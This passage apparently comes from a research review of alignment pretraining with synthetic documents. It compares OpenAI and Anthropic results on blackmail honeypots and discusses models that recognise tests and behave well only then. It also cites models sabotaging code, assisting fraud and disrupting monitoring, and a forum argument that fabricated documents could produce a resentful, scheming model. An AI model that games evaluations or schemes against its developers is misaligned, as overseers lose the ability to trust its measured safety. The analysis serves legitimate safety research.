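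But it is unclear what then selected good behaviour. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, not honesty or restraint. The supervised examples might have shown a cooperative assistant, or the test prompts might have suggested the right behaviour. Something in reasoning training may also favour alignment, since scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI proposes that salient failures help a model learn good tendencies from fewer examples, but it had no safety examples to test this with.

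A simpler explanation may be that any coherent documents would have helped. The copy without documents skipped the extra stage, so the other two had trained on 340 million more tokens. A fourth copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text would test this, and repeated runs would show how much the scores vary by chance.

To confirm the salience explanation, researchers would first need to probe the copies before reasoning training. If it is correct, both sets of alignment documents should make aligned and misaligned behaviour easier to tell apart than unrelated text does. The researchers could then give every copy the same small amount of safety training, and the two copies with alignment documents should learn more from it. Those two should also learn faster from a small dataset that rewards misbehaviour, because training can select a clear concept of misalignment as easily as a clear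 concept of alignment. If the documents had only made the model better behaved, they should slow that training down. If salience is the cause, developers could use cautionary tales as well as admiring ones, but would depend entirely on later supervision to select aligned behaviour.

### Why the results differ

The reports disagree less than their headlines suggest, because OpenAI's aligned documents did reduce blackmail, the behaviour Anthropic studied most closely. The amount of text explains little of the difference between them. OpenAI wondered whether 340 million tokens were too few, but Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from over 60% to 25% with just over 300 million.

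Anthropic's documents discussed the principles in a constitution, and Claude rewrote and scored them before training. The documents OpenAI used describe an AI choosing between two actions, and two smaller models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote them. OpenAI tried only this one collection and says other kinds of documents might work better. Anthropic compared many datasets and kept the ones that worked. It held its honeypot tests out of most of the training, but its researchers still used them to choose data, so the best scores probably overstate somewhat how well the method works.

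The models also differed in their later training. Anthropic and Google DeepMind went on to train theirs on data that favoured the documents' values, at least in part, while OpenAI did not. If documents only prepare a model for supervision, they should have less effect when that supervision doesn't follow. Baines and colleagues' finding that documents lost much of their influence under reinforcement learning is consistent with this.

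*Shallow Beliefs* suggests another possible explanation. Its documents could steer later training when they linked two previously unrelated things, such as reward hacking and a particular ethical stance, but not when they were meant to break the existing link between reward hacking and misalignment. After learning to hack, models that had read that reward hacking was acceptable had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not. Similarly, facts about Claude's constitution are mostly new to a base model, while a story about a trustworthy AI contradicts decades of science fiction. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories also contradicted that fiction and still helped.

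None of Anthropic's comparisons used documents about badly behaved AIs. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. OpenAI's results suggest that stories about unkind AIs might also have provided some of the same benefit.

### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave well because it has detected a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the original blackmail study, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, describes a more direct test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 representing fake or suspicious content, some of which had grown stronger during alignment training. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved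 more.

Anthropic's best-known result is difficult to interpret. The company says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Anthropic left the full results of an expanded version of the same tests out of the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison (2025) quotes, because the model's responses had often described the scenarios as looking like tests. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in them to represent its behaviour in real situations. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were also the only production models that Anthropic had trained on imitation honeypots. A good blackmail score may be weak evidence about other failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

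Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a model says it is being tested. Bharadwaj summarizes work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that such remarks inflate measured safety and became more common after additional reinforcement learning, the only difference between the two OLMo models compared. In contrast, *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports that inserting these remarks into the written reasoning of eight open models, or removing them, barely changed the models' answers. Both findings could hold if the remarks are a symptom of recognition, because deleting them would leave the recognition in place, whereas suppressing internal features might not. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text sometimes revealed such recognition in simulated blackmail tests when the model had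 not mentioned it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an independent evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. More realistic tests would help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give these models, so a well-informed model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

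Added documents could also make models better at recognizing tests. A model that has read thousands of stories about AIs facing shutdown should find it easier to recognize such a scenario. It could then learn "behave well when this looks like a test" instead of "behave well", and every honeypot result would fit both equally well. OpenAI raises this possibility for its own experiment. Its two substantial gains came on tests that researchers had invented, one of them a version of the widely published blackmail scenario. The test based on real ChatGPT conversations showed no substantial gain. This pattern is what one would expect if the gains came from the model recognizing the tests, but two tests are too few to establish that.

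The models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so they couldn't have learned about it in pretraining. But they could still have detected that the scenario was artificial. A better check would be to suppress the features for fake content in two models, one trained with the documents and one without, and see whether the model trained with them still behaves better.

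### Whether the documents could breed distrust

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that documents might improve today's models but corrupt more capable ones. According to the post, a capable model should be able to tell that these documents are fabricated, because nothing else in the training data refers to the events they describe. There is some evidence that base models treat information differently depending on the apparent quality of its source.

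The author then considers what sort of character would fit a model that knows this about its own training. One example from fiction is the child who discovers that its parents have hidden the real world from it, and rebels. The training data also contain genuine discussions of how to control AI, which would seem to confirm that the model's makers don't trust it. Under the persona selection model, the fabricated documents would themselves be evidence about the assistant's character, and might favour a resentful one that schemes against its developers. The author calls this speculative and prefers training data that are truthful about the world. A constitution is acceptable on this view because it states principles without inventing facts.

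One commenter replied that there is no empirical evidence for this resentment, and that a model without a good starting character seems more likely to resent post-training than a well-disposed model is to resent the documents it was trained on earlier. The commenter also cited an experiment in which models absorbed a document's claims almost equally well whether or not its source seemed reliable. The author answered that the experiment used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in alignment pretraining, and that it also found implanted beliefs to be brittle when they contradicted basic facts about the world. Larger models know more such facts, so more of the beliefs they learn from the documents may be brittle.

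Another commenter questioned the timing. A model would have to understand its situation while reading the documents, or recall them in detail later. By then it would have read synthetic text on many subjects and would have no obvious reason to single out the texts about alignment. And if the documents gave the model a good character before it understood its situation, they would already have served their purpose. The author agreed about the timing but thought a model would care more about false accounts of the world than about invented mathematics exercises.

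The companies treat these documents alike, but some could deceive a reader and others could not. A story that is plainly fiction would not, while Google DeepMind's imitation Reddit threads describe things that Gemini never did. Anthropic told Claude to avoid inventing facts about the wider world and to include some criticism of the constitution, but allowed documents to be falsely presented as Anthropic blog posts.

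*Shallow Beliefs* comes closest to providing evidence of a backfire. Documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable made a model somewhat more willing to disrupt the monitoring of AI systems, even before it had learned to hack. The researchers suggest that the model may have reacted negatively to the belief they were trying to instil. That would be a reaction to the documents' content, and it doesn't indicate that the model had identified who wrote them or why.

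Both sides of the exchange support telling the model what the documents are for, and the first commenter doubted that this would make them less effective. Another reply to *Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggests asking an existing model whether it consents to a change in its training, and writing explanations that a model would still accept if it knew their purpose. Developers could also give more weight to real documents about cooperation, but both the author and the commenter who raised the idea thought there might not be enough of them. Researchers could test disclosure fairly cheaply by training two copies of a model on the same documents and labeling the documents as synthetic for only one copy. They would later show both copies a full account of their training and compare how far each then trusted its developers and behaved as the documents describe.
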